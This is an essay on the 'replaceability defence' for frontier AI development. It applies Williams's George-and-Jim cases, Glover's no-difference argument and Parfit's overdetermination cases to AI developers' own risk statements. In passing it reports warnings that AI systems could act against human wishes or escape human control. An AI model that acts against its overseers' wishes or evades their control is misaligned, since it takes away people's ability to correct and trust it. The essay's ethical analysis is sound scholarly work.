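# Does "someone else would build it" make frontier AI development permissible?

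## The argument and the people who use it

Frontier AI development is the building of artificial intelligence systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. It is done by a handful of companies, the frontier developers, of which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known. They train very large models on text, code and images, sell access to them, and spend the income and a great deal of investors' money on training larger ones. They aim to build systems far more capable than today's products. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this goal as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it likely to arrive if present trends hold for another year or two. Others speak of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at practically everything.

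Many people who found, run or join frontier AI companies also believe that the technology could kill everyone. When asked why they build it, they often answer that someone else would build it anyway, and perhaps someone worse. This is a version of the replaceability defence, which holds that an act is permissible if someone else would have done the same or worse had the agent refrained. The defence is much older than AI. Arms dealers and officials serving bad governments have used it, and philosophers know it best from Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist offered a job in weapons research that will go to a keener man if George refuses.

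### The danger the builders describe

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about the danger. Its founders wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, but "we aren't confident it will go well." When the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it gave investors some 94 pages of risk factors. Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that these include a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mills, in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), noted the company's admission that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form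 S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) give the company's legal purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

Amodei describes fairly specific routes to catastrophe: AI could help someone make biological weapons that threaten millions of people, AI systems could act on their own against human wishes, and rulers could seize power with automated armies and surveillance. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

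Some of this evidence calls for caution, because lawyers write risk factors partly to head off lawsuits and leave little out. A figure such as 10% is also a personal guess with no agreed method behind it, and many researchers think it far too high. But the moral question depends largely on what a developer believes when deciding to build. A developer who thinks the danger is negligible doesn't need the replaceability defence, but one who puts it at one in ten needs that defence or something like it. A one-in-ten chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, a risk no regulator would accept when licensing a power station.

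### The defence in their own words

OpenAI began with a version of the argument. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was "going to happen anyway", it would seem good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit, with start-up pay for the staff. Musk replied that it was "Probably worth a conversation", and OpenAI opened that December. Altman's email surfaced in Musk's later lawsuit, and the full text appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

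Altman's sentence combines a forecast (AI will come whatever we do) with a preference about who should build it, but he gives no reason in the email for thinking Google would be a worse builder. Within six years, some AI developers had come to see Google, Musk and OpenAI each as the wrong ones to control the technology. Two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, gave a reason for distrusting Google when they wrote to Musk in September 2017. They said OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which they and Musk feared from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) But they were writing to object that Musk's own terms would offer him a path to "unilateral absolute control" of AGI. In 2021, seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. Several former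 employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group thought OpenAI's leaders were careless about safety and did not trust them with such a powerful technology.

Anthropic states the defence in Claude's Constitution, a January 2026 document that sets out the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. The company acknowledges that its position is peculiar, since it thinks AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history yet develops it. It calls this "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less. It grants that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and says that it takes full responsibility for its actions anyway. Rivals'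 actions are also a factor in Anthropic's scaling policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models. Amodei argues similarly, at least as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads him. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, complains that Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* ends by "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless".

Signatories of a statement in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) object that Anthropic warns of AI that could improve itself and escape human control, "yet races to build it first." This objection is incomplete, because the replaceability defence is meant to explain why a developer would build what it warns against. A critic also has to show either that Anthropic's bet is a bad one or that even a good bet would not make building the technology right.

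Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, relies on the argument more than anyone else quoted so far. In November 2025 he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's constitution, and he published his reasons. He wrote that the technology has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the medical and economic benefits do not at present justify the risk. In his view, "the only viable justifications" for attempting superintelligence are those that point to other people who may build it anyway. He noted that it is also extremely possible to give bad justifications of this kind, for instance by adding that one wants to be part of the action. He does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down by itself, but he considers the present situation unacceptable because he thinks no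 private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human.

That is one man's view, and it applies to superintelligence rather than to every new model. Developers who expect very large benefits, or who rate the danger lower, would say they have other justifications. The industry certainly emphasized benefits when it testified to the US Senate. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, and sorted passages of a few lines each into themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly expressed the beliefs that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies build it to serve American values. Senators took up all three beliefs. On inevitability, William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that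 "The AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Leach chose these quotations as illustrations and does not count how often each theme came up, so the study is good evidence that the idea was current in the room, but not of how many people there held it. Leach acknowledges that Altman never explicitly called AI inevitable, but finds the assumption throughout his testimony. Leach also points to a contradiction between industry witnesses' descriptions of AI as unstoppable and their warnings that anything beyond light regulation would hold it back.

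The replaceability defence does not require AI to be inevitable. If AI is inevitable, no law or treaty can prevent it. A developer who appeals to replacement need only claim that one company's abstaining would not prevent it, which leaves open that a law binding every company might. Carlsmith makes this weaker claim and supports global restraint. The weaker claim also seems to be the one that keeps researchers in their jobs. Stanciuc reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said researchers in the labs see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Coxon found this reason inadequate and left the industry.

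### The argument in steps

None of these people sets the reasoning out as a proof, and Altman's email was a business proposal with no explicit moral claim in it. As an argument about wrongdoing, it would run as follows:

1. If I do not build it, someone else will, about as soon and no more safely.
2. So my building it leaves nobody worse off.
3. An act that leaves nobody worse off wrongs nobody.
4. So I wrong nobody.

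Premise 1 is a forecast that a substitute exists, would arrive at about the same time, and would take no more care. Evidence can bear on each of these claims. Premise 3 is a moral principle, and no forecast can support it. To wrong someone is to violate a duty owed to them, which gives them a complaint against the agent. According to premise 3, nobody has such a complaint unless the act made things worse for them.

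Step 2 links the two, and it depends on reading "worse off" as worse off than if the agent had not acted. A person injured by an AI system is worse off than before, but the defender argues that the person would have suffered as much anyway. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the developer builds, and q the probability if the developer refrains. Step 2 requires that the counterfactual difference in risk, p − q, be zero or less.

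Both numbers have to measure the total risk to the world, including the risk from rivals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company's system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carries 15%. If the rival drops out when the careful company builds, the total risk falls from 15% to 10%. If the rival builds as well, and the two risks are independent, the careful company raises the total to 1 − (0.90 × 0.85), or 23.5%, even though its system is the safer of the two.

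The defence comes in two versions, which rely on different parts of the argument. In the equal-replacement version, a substitute would do about as much harm, so p equals q and refusing changes nothing. This version needs every step, especially premise 3, because a developer who changes nothing has no good result to set against the danger. Small differences can also defeat it. If one more company at the frontier raises the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, through haste or by spurring others on, the expected death toll is eight million. "About as soon" also has to be nearly exact, since a year's delay would allow another year of safety research.

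According to the safer-developer version, a substitute would do more harm, so taking part reduces the danger. Here p is less than q. Altman's email and the constitution's "calculated bet" are both examples of this version. It depends on stronger factual claims, since the substitute must be worse and the developer's presence must hold it back or improve its conduct. But its moral claim is less demanding, because a defender can replace premise 3 with the more familiar principle that one may do a dangerous thing to prevent a more dangerous one. The argument can also hold if taking part loses some time, provided the gain in safety is larger.

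However, it does not establish step 4 as easily, because total risk can fall while some people end up worse off. Suppose the careful company's model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, and the careless company's model would have done greater damage somewhere else. The world is better off overall, but the hospital's patients are worse off, so step 2 is false for them. The most the developer can tell them is that building was permissible on balance.

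Step 4 does not by itself show that building is permissible, either. Some philosophers think that an act can be wrong even if no particular person has a complaint about it, for example because it compromises the agent's integrity or because the result is bad when every developer reasons the same way. The defender needs a further premise that rules out such wrongs to get from "I wrong nobody" to "I may do it".

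### Wrong, justification and excuse

Different answers to an accusation claim different things. Suppose a man rides off on his neighbour's bicycle without asking her. If she once told him to use it whenever he liked, he has done no wrong and has nothing to defend. If he takes it to fetch a doctor for an injured child, he has a justification, a reason that makes the act permissible. If he takes it because it looks exactly like his own, he has only an excuse, which lessens his blame but leaves the act wrong. Nobody would call him a thief, but he had no right to the bicycle and must return it once he learns of his mistake.

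The mistaken rider shows how an act can be blameless and still wrong. He wronged his neighbour because of what he did to her, but she should blame him only if she could fairly have expected someone who knew what he knew to act differently. The errand to the doctor shows how a permissible act can still give someone grounds for complaint. If the neighbour missed her train because of it, she can hardly say that he should have left the child lying there, but she can still expect him to explain and probably to pay her taxi fare.

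The bicycle case can illustrate both versions of the defence. Suppose the man keeps the bicycle for himself because a thief was about to take it. His neighbour loses it either way, so by steps 1 to 4 he does not wrong her. Few people will accept that, which is a reason to doubt premise 3. If he instead takes it to keep it from the thief and returns it that evening, he seems to do nothing wrong. The comparison with AI is loose, since a bicycle has a clear owner, and philosophers disagree about what people owe each other when an act imposes only a risk of harm. Still, it suggests that the safer-developer version has a stronger moral basis.

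Step 4 is the boldest answer a developer can give, because it leaves nothing to justify or excuse. Anthropic's "calculated bet" is more modest. It reads as a justification, since the company admits the danger and gives a reason for accepting it. Anthropic also takes full responsibility despite commercial pressure, so it appears to reject the excuse that competition forced it to act.

Much depends on whether someone else would in fact build it. A developer might have good evidence that a rival would, and still be wrong. Philosophers who think permissibility depends on the facts would say the developer acted impermissibly but has an excuse. Those who think it depends on the agent's evidence might say the developer was justified. Both would require the belief to be reasonable, but frontier developers have an enormous financial interest in holding it.

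Even if the safer-developer version of the argument succeeds, the people the developer puts at risk may still have a complaint like that of the neighbour who missed her train. They could ask for an explanation, every reasonable precaution, and perhaps a say in the decision. Compensation would ordinarily settle such a complaint, but here it is mostly unavailable. According to Nolan, Anthropic told its investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

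## George the chemist and the appeal to integrity

Philosophers usually approach the replaceability defence through a story about a job offer. The story comes from *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends and Bernard Williams attacks utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His poor health limits the jobs he could do. His wife supports the family, and the strain is already harming their small children. An older chemist who knows all this offers to get George a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist is not keen on them either, but he points out that the job and the laboratory will still exist if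 George refuses. He also knows that the post would otherwise go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples about the work and would probably pursue it with greater zeal. He admits in confidence that he wants George in the post partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

The older chemist's advice contains both versions of the defence. He tells George that the job will exist anyway, so refusing gains nothing, which is the equal-replacement version. Because the rival is zealous, George would also slow the weapons down by taking the job, which is the safer-developer version. It is hard to imagine a case more favourable to the defence, since the substitute is a real person who is ready to start, the older man knows him to be worse, and George's children would benefit as well. Williams nevertheless judged that accepting was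 the wrong answer.

### Responsibility for what other people do

A utilitarian finds George's question easy. If all that matters is how much good and harm the world contains, George need only compare the world in which he takes the post with the world in which the rival takes it, and choose the better one. Who does the work doesn't affect the comparison. Williams pointed out that, on this view, if George refuses the post knowing that this will lead to a worse outcome, he is as responsible for that outcome as if he had produced it himself. Williams called this negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do.

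He illustrated it with a second story, about a man called Jim. While on a botanical expedition, Jim wanders into a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, picked at random, as a warning to protesters. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one himself. If Jim declines, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty as planned. Jim has no chance of overpowering anyone, and the captives are begging him to accept.

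Williams thought the utilitarian was "probably right" about Jim, but he complained that a utilitarian reaches the answer too easily, by ignoring Pedro's own intentions. If Jim declines, twenty people die because the captain and Pedro mean to kill them. Jim's refusal gives them the opportunity, but it doesn't make them shoot, and a captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. The same holds for George's rival, who would develop the weapons because he was willing to.

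Williams left the difference between the two verdicts partly unexplained. He suggested that it might matter that Jim's captives are actual people in front of him, while the people at risk in other cases are hypothetical, in the future, or elsewhere. He also wondered how far an objection to killing people is just an objection to their being killed. To the extent that it is, Jim should set his scruple aside, because shooting one captive saves nineteen. Jim also has a stronger case than George because the captive he shoots would have died within minutes anyway, and the people at risk have asked him to do it. A developer who says that a more careless company would do more damage is claiming to be in a position like Jim's, but has neither a captain's explicit offer nor anything like the captives' plea.

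In *Williams on negative responsibility and integrity* (1974), John Harris objected to the attack on negative responsibility, arguing that the doctrine is not itself a problem. Nancy Davis argued the same in 1980. *Preliminary objection to Williams*, a short commentary on the debate, gives the intuition that we naturally try to stop an evil agent. A bystander who could have stopped Pedro with a word but kept silent would be responsible for twenty deaths, even though Pedro fired the shots.

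Williams can accept most of this. He wrote that Jim could hardly call the shooting none of his business, and that the relatives of the dead could truthfully tell Jim he might have prevented it. But Williams rejected the idea that a person is *just as much* responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. Stopping the rival is also different from doing the rival's work for him. If George ought to hinder weapons research, he could campaign against the laboratory, or warn its funders about the man they are about to hire, without making weapons. Harris's point does limit what George can claim, though. If George refuses and the rival's extra zeal produces a deadlier gas, George cannot say that it had nothing to do with him. He can say only that it was mainly the rival's doing, which will satisfy people less if the gas is deadlier.

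### What George's integrity settles

Williams's main objection concerned George himself. He used "integrity" in close to its literal sense, to mean the wholeness of a life in which a person acts from his own convictions. People can drop most of their projects when someone else's need is greater. Williams used the word "commitments" for the projects with which a person is most deeply identified, and around which he may have built his life. If George's opposition to chemical weapons is such a commitment, the utilitarian would have him count it as one satisfaction among everybody's, and set it aside because another man's enthusiasm for the research has tipped the total against it. Williams called that demand absurd and, "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity."

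A utilitarian might count George's distress as one of the harms of taking the job. Williams thought this would not help, because the distress expresses George's belief that the work is wrong. Once George treats it as just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's feelings and lives, he has adopted the utilitarian's point of view, from which the distress looks irrational and counts for very little.

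Marshall (2025) reads the objection as a claim about how people deliberate, and gives the example of a committed vegetarian reading a menu. For her, the taste of the schnitzel is no reason to order it, so she does not weigh it against the interests of the pig. Similarly, George does not start out neutral and then find that other considerations outweigh his convictions. Venkatesh, whose doctoral thesis *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* defends utilitarianism, also takes the objection to be about how George thinks, and notes that Williams later denied that he meant the two stories as counterexamples.

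On this reading, George has a reason to refuse that the utilitarian leaves out, but it concerns George and gives the weapons' victims no complaint. Williams observed that George's wife has some reason to be interested in George's integrity, whereas the captives in Jim's case "quite properly, have no interest in Jim's." People who might be exposed to the laboratory's gas have no interest in George's integrity either. They would prefer that George got the post, because he would be worse at it than the other chemist. If he wrongs them by taking it, the explanation must lie in what the gas does to them and in his part in making it, not in his integrity. So the example doesn't count against the principle that an act wrongs nobody unless it leaves someone worse off.

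The appeal to integrity also gives other chemists no reason to refuse. If George's wife had the doctorate, she could take the job without betraying any conviction. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use George's case against weapons research in general, because it implies that the fewer scruples a chemist has, the freer he is to do the work. Williams also said, more broadly, that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, which would apply to her as much as to George. The research would then be her doing even if someone else were ready to replace her, but that wouldn't settle whether it was wrong.

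George's integrity can be outweighed as a reason to refuse. Venkatesh reports Elizabeth Ashford's reply that any plausible moral theory will ask people to set their commitments aside in an emergency, and Williams seems to allow this in Jim's case. Some people put the chance of human extinction at one in ten, which would clearly be an emergency. If joining a frontier developer would clearly and substantially lower that chance, an engineer with George's scruples could hardly refuse on grounds of integrity alone. The difficulty is knowing whether joining would have that effect, since no one can stipulate the facts about a company as Williams did about George's rival.

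### Engels at the office

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, argues that the appeal to integrity applies to very few real choices. He defends people who take high-paying but morally controversial jobs, in oil or finance for example, so they can give the money away. He grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but gives two reasons why most people are not in George's position.

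The appeal to integrity may fail for some people because they lack the relevant commitments. Many graduates have no deep conviction against working for an oil company, and many are too young to have settled convictions at all, so choosing a career is partly a way of deciding what to care about. A commitment may also rest on a mistake. MacAskill imagines a climate campaigner who recoils from the oil industry because people who work in it usually harm the environment. If she could do more for the climate by taking an oil job and giving away her salary, her own deeper commitment implies that she is mistaken to recoil, and integrity requires her to change her attitude.

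MacAskill's real-life example is Friedrich Engels, a committed communist who worked at a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing costs. MacAskill thinks Engels showed *more* integrity by doing this than he would have by deciding he could not bear to work there. He adds that anyone who objects to such careers on grounds of integrity must be able to explain why Engels was admirable.

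Williams has little to retract about people who lack such commitments, because he never argued that everyone in George's position must refuse the job. The charge that George is mistaken works only if his conviction is ultimately about results. If he wants there to be as few chemical weapons as possible, the older chemist has shown him that he is wrong about how to achieve that. But he may also believe that he must not make such weapons himself, and the fact that another man would make more of them doesn't show that this belief is false. MacAskill could answer that the belief puts George's clean hands above other people's lives, and many would agree. That would still be an argument that George has the wrong convictions, and until he accepts it, nobody can tell him that integrity requires him to take the job.

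Engels is also a poor match for George. His work at the firm did little to defeat communism. The firm made money, like many others, and he diverted some of it to the cause. George's work would be to produce what he opposes. A closer parallel would be an Engels who joined the Prussian police to hunt down communists because a keener officer would otherwise take the job and catch more of them. He might be right to do it, but he would be an odd example of integrity.

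In her half of Taylor and Gaita's *Integrity* (1981), Gabriele Taylor argues that George's opposition to these weapons must be connected with more general views about how to treat people, which he also expresses in bringing up his children. At the laboratory he would either fail to live by those views consistently or reshape them to fit his work, and Taylor finds it difficult to see how he could do either without deceiving himself. Venkatesh, though a utilitarian, thinks some reshaping likely. Once in the job, George would hear more arguments for chemical weapons, have to give up campaigning against them, and acquire a financial interest in their future. Such a change is not inevitable, since Engels remained a communist. But it would weaken the older chemist's argument, because the advantage of hiring George is that he is reluctant, and if the job wore his reluctance away, the laboratory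 would still end up with a zealous chemist.

### The poison-gas chemists

Williams conceded that examples like his arbitrarily cut off the alternatives, and thought this might be particularly true of George's case. He later defended such examples in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), writing that they were "extremely schematic" but showed how little room moral theories leave for anyone's actual experience. The history of chemical weapons supplies some of the detail he left out.

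According to Schummer's *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research* (2018), thousands of chemists, including leading figures in all the major belligerent countries, worked voluntarily and eagerly on chemical weapons during the First World War. In Germany about 1,000 scientists eventually worked on chemical warfare, most of them in industry. Around 150 worked at or through a single institute in Berlin, including the future Nobel laureates Otto Hahn, James Franck and Gustav Hertz. The typical recruit was more like George's rival than like George, so the older chemist's claim that someone else would take the job looks realistic. A German chemist who declined such a post in 1916 would very probably have had a willing successor.

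George might consider a compromise in which he takes the post but works only on protection. In that war, however, better gas masks also made gas a more effective weapon because, as Schummer points out, they let assault troops advance over ground their own side had just poisoned.

Schummer dismisses the chemists' excuses, including the excuse that somebody else would have done it. He compares it to stealing money from the hand of a man lying unconscious in the street because the next passer-by would otherwise take it, a defence no court would accept. Like the case of the man who keeps his neighbour's bicycle because a thief was about to take it, this is an objection to the equal-replacement version of the argument. It doesn't quite answer the older chemist's argument that George would do less harm than his rival.

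Schummer also argues that utilitarians must condemn all weapons research, because every later use of a weapon, by anyone, is among the consequences of inventing it. But a utilitarian would compare those uses with what would have happened if the inventor had not done the work. If a colleague would have found the same gas a month later, most of the deaths would have happened anyway. Schummer's argument therefore assumes the point at issue when applied to a chemist in an ordinary post, though it is much stronger against the man who ran the Berlin institute.

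### From George to a founder

Fritz Haber helped create Germany's chemical weapons programme rather than filling an existing post in it. A professor of chemistry, he became a scientific adviser in the German war department, proposed chlorine as a weapon, and worked out a plan for using it that the army's commander accepted. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops under his scientific supervision released about 168 tons of the gas towards unprepared British and French lines. His institute grew from fewer than 20 employees in 1914 to close to 2,000 in 1918. Schummer credits him with building, almost single-handedly, the links between university, industry, army and government on which the programme depended.

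Gas warfare could have begun even without Haber. French troops had used tear-gas grenades in August 1914, and other German chemists had developed tear-gas weapons before he proposed chlorine, so a defender could argue that someone would eventually have moved on to lethal gas. But his programme changed what others did. The British made their own chlorine attack, on Haber's model, in September 1915, and the two sides then introduced one new poison after another. According to Schummer, Haber was fully aware that he had started an arms race that all sides had to join to avoid losing the war.

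Someone who founds a frontier AI company is more like Haber than like George in this respect, whatever the differences in their aims. George would fill an existing post, so if he accepts, he displaces the rival and the laboratory has as many chemists as it would have had anyway. A founder raises money, recruits staff and sets up a new programme, which may add to those already running rather than replace one. Google's DeepMind kept operating after OpenAI opened, and OpenAI kept operating after Anthropic's founders left it. George would be doing the equivalent if he opened a second weapons laboratory and staffed it with chemists who had misgivings.

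Opening a second laboratory might still reduce the danger, for instance by drawing away the first one's best people, but the older chemist's advice would not support doing so. He could say that the job would not go away because it already existed. A founder who wants to say the same has to claim that someone else would have started a similar company at about the same time. That other founder is usually hypothetical, whereas the older chemist knew George's rival and what he was like. The founder also has to predict how competitors will respond. George can treat his rival's conduct as fixed, since nothing suggests that the rival would work harder because George had been offered the post first.

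The founder of a well-known company is also much more visible than George, whom Williams thought too obscure to set a bad precedent. Williams noted that a precedent can do harm even when the original act was the best one available, because people copy it without noticing that their circumstances differ. A cautious founder who warns of extinction and builds the technology anyway may encourage ambitious but less cautious people to build it too.

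What integrity requires of founders depends on what they want. A founder who has wanted since childhood to build a thinking machine betrays no commitment by building it, and might betray one by stopping. A founder who would prefer that nobody built it, and builds it only because of what competitors intend, lets other people's projects determine their life's central work, which is what Williams found so alienating in the advice to George. Anthropic's "calculated bet" somewhat resembles this second case, since the company says that a wiser civilization would be developing AI more cautiously. Its founders may well find that painful. But the people their systems put at risk have no more interest in the founders' integrity than the captives had in Jim's, and any complaint they have is about the risk.

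## Whether an act that changes nothing can be wrong

Suppose George takes the weapons job, and his rival for it was no keener and no more able than he is. The laboratory produces the same gas in the same month as it would have with the rival, and the gas kills the same people. Those people would seem to have a complaint against George, who made the gas. But they would have died even if he had turned the job down, so it is hard to say what he did to them. The puzzle is hardest for consequentialists, such as utilitarians, who judge acts only by their results. By that standard, George seems to have done nothing wrong, because his taking the job made the results no worse.

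Jonathan Glover's *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a paper he published in English in 1975, begins with a scientist very like George. He thinks it would be better if his country did no research on chemical and biological weapons, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he does not. People were defending British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover warned that once we accept this defence, it is hard to find a wicked act it would not cover, because somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer, supervise a Nazi gas chamber or torture prisoners for the South African police. Most of us would not take the argument seriously in those cases, but Glover thought it very difficult to refute and in the end partly accepted it.

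### Stolen beans and filled vacancies

People who say that their acts make no difference often mean only that they make a small one. Someone who gives nothing to famine relief may say that a donation would be a drop in the ocean. Glover thought such people were usually misled by the scale of the problem, since a donation that saves one life does as much good as it would if nobody else were starving. But sometimes the effect really is tiny. If one household runs an electric heater during a power shortage, the whole community may lose electricity for an extra hundredth of a second, which nobody will notice.

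Glover distinguished two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, a sharp line between one result and another. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and a vote that doesn't bring either candidate to the line has no effect on who wins. The power shortage has only a discrimination threshold, the point at which a gradual change becomes large enough to notice. Every heater lengthens the power cut a little, whether or not anyone can tell.

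He imagined a village where 100 unarmed people are eating lunch to show that effects too small to notice still count. A hundred hungry bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's lunch at gunpoint. A week later they plan to do it again but have moral doubts, so one of them suggests a different method. Each bowl holds 100 beans, and nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but each bandit believes he has harmed nobody.

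Glover answered that an effect too small to notice counts as a fraction of a noticeable harm, not as zero. He called this the principle of divisibility. If 100 acts together do noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it. Each bandit took 100 beans in each of the two weeks, so each stole one lunch's worth of food both times.

This principle doesn't help against George, however. If a bandit stays at home and nobody replaces him, the villagers keep 100 beans between them, so by going he deprives them of 100 beans, however thinly he spreads the loss. But if a hundred-and-first bandit would take his place, 100 thieves come either way and the villagers keep nothing. His going then makes no difference to them, and dividing the total loss by 100 can't change that.

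A frontier developer might say that it is only one company among several and adds little to the total danger. This is the bandits' argument, and the principle of divisibility answers it. A developer who says that someone else would build the same system is making George's argument, which needs a different answer.

Glover thought the common reply, "What if everyone did the same?", doesn't help, because the answer depends on how we describe the act, a point he took from the philosopher David Lyons. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, there would be far more chemical weapons. But George's act, fully described, is taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and everyone in his position could do that without producing any extra weapons.

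Glover also rejected the appeal to fairness. He argued that a man who stops pushing a car uphill makes the others push harder, but a person who doesn't vote makes voting no harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, points out that people who care about fairness think it bad to leave one's share undone even when this burdens nobody. That may be a good reason to vote, but it hardly applies to George, who isn't leaving a common task to other people.

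### Side effects and clean hands

Glover found a more promising reply in the side effects of taking the job. If George refuses, he can look for socially useful research, whereas the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. If his colleagues respect him, taking the job makes weapons research more respectable, and refusing on principle does a little to discredit it. Refusing also leaves him free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can without being fired, he will have to deceive people for years. Glover thought this might make him less honest in the rest of his life and lead him to despise himself.

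Side effects will not always be enough to make such an act wrong. Glover admitted that one can imagine a scientist whom nobody listens to, who has a large family to support and almost no chance of other work. George is very nearly in this position, but the founder of a frontier company is well known and has plenty of other work to choose from. So side effects matter much more in a founder's case, though they do not all count against building. A respected founder might use their influence to raise other companies' standards, which would support the safer-developer version of the defence.

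Glover thought people underrated a kind of side effect he called a spiral. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, so still fewer people buy it. When a small party wins more votes, it begins to look like a possible winner and attracts more voters. An act that seems to change nothing may help to start or feed a spiral. A new frontier company could start or feed one if its arrival persuaded rivals to hurry and investors to fund still more companies. It would then have made a difference, even if somebody else would have built the same model. To keep the equal-replacement version, a defender would have to claim that the substitute would have set off the same spiral at about the same time. Glover warned that people usually can't tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow, so any estimate of this effect is partly guesswork.

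Some people will feel that George should keep out of weapons research whatever the side effects. They could put it on a list of acts that nobody may ever do, but Glover complained that such a list would be very long and that nobody has explained how to decide what goes on it. They could instead appeal to what Glover called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's Nobel lecture. Solzhenitsyn said that a brave person can at least refuse to take part in lies, so that even if lies come into the world and rule it, they don't do so through him. Someone who holds this principle can agree that weapons research is bad because of its results, and add that he will not be the one who brings them about.

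The Solzhenitsyn principle does apply to replacement, because it gives weight to who does the harm. Glover thought it gave this too much weight. A person who follows it avoids doing harm himself, but other people will probably suffer as a result, as they would if Jim let twenty captives die to avoid shooting one. Glover suggested that the principle attracts us because we confuse judging acts with judging people. We can admire a man who cannot bring himself to shoot a captive and still think he ought to have done it. Glover was less impressed by an imaginary Jim who explains that he has read Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity, even though nineteen captives he could have saved will die.

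He concluded that we should accept the argument from no difference where side effects do not defeat it. At the end of the paper, he added that people who accept it should sometimes not say so in public, because most people are not subtle reasoners and tend to favour themselves, so the argument would do harm if it became popular. This is awkward for frontier developers, who give their version of it in public, although publishing it also lets other people check the reasoning.

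### Two killers

Derek Parfit tried to show that an act can be wrong even if it makes no difference by itself. But his chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), first accepts much of the replaceability defence. Suppose you can save either J's life or K's arm. If you don't save J, someone else certainly will, but nobody else can save K's arm. Parfit says you should save the arm. Saving J's life would benefit him in the ordinary sense, but this benefit shouldn't count in your decision because he will live anyway. Likewise, Parfit holds that, for moral purposes, an act harms people only if they would have been better off had the agent acted differently. It follows that George harms nobody if he has an exact substitute.

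Parfit then describes two killers, X and Y, who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him. This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more causes act together and each is enough to produce the result. If either killer had not fired, the man would still have died from the other's bullet, so neither killer harms him in Parfit's sense. If we look only at the effects of each act, we must conclude that neither killer does wrong, which Parfit calls absurd.

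Parfit argues that an act which harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. X and Y each act wrongly because together they kill the man. This principle needs a limit, because the man would also have survived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, and Astaire is not to blame. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is X and Y without Astaire.

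The principle applies fairly easily to several laboratories that build at once. Suppose three companies release models that all give usable instructions for making the same deadly virus, and a criminal would have used whichever one he could get. Each company can truthfully say that the victims would have died even without its model. But they would have lived if, and only if, all three companies had held back. The smallest group whose restraint would have saved them therefore contains all three, and each has acted wrongly. A fourth company, whose program only translates menus, is outside the group, as Fred Astaire was.

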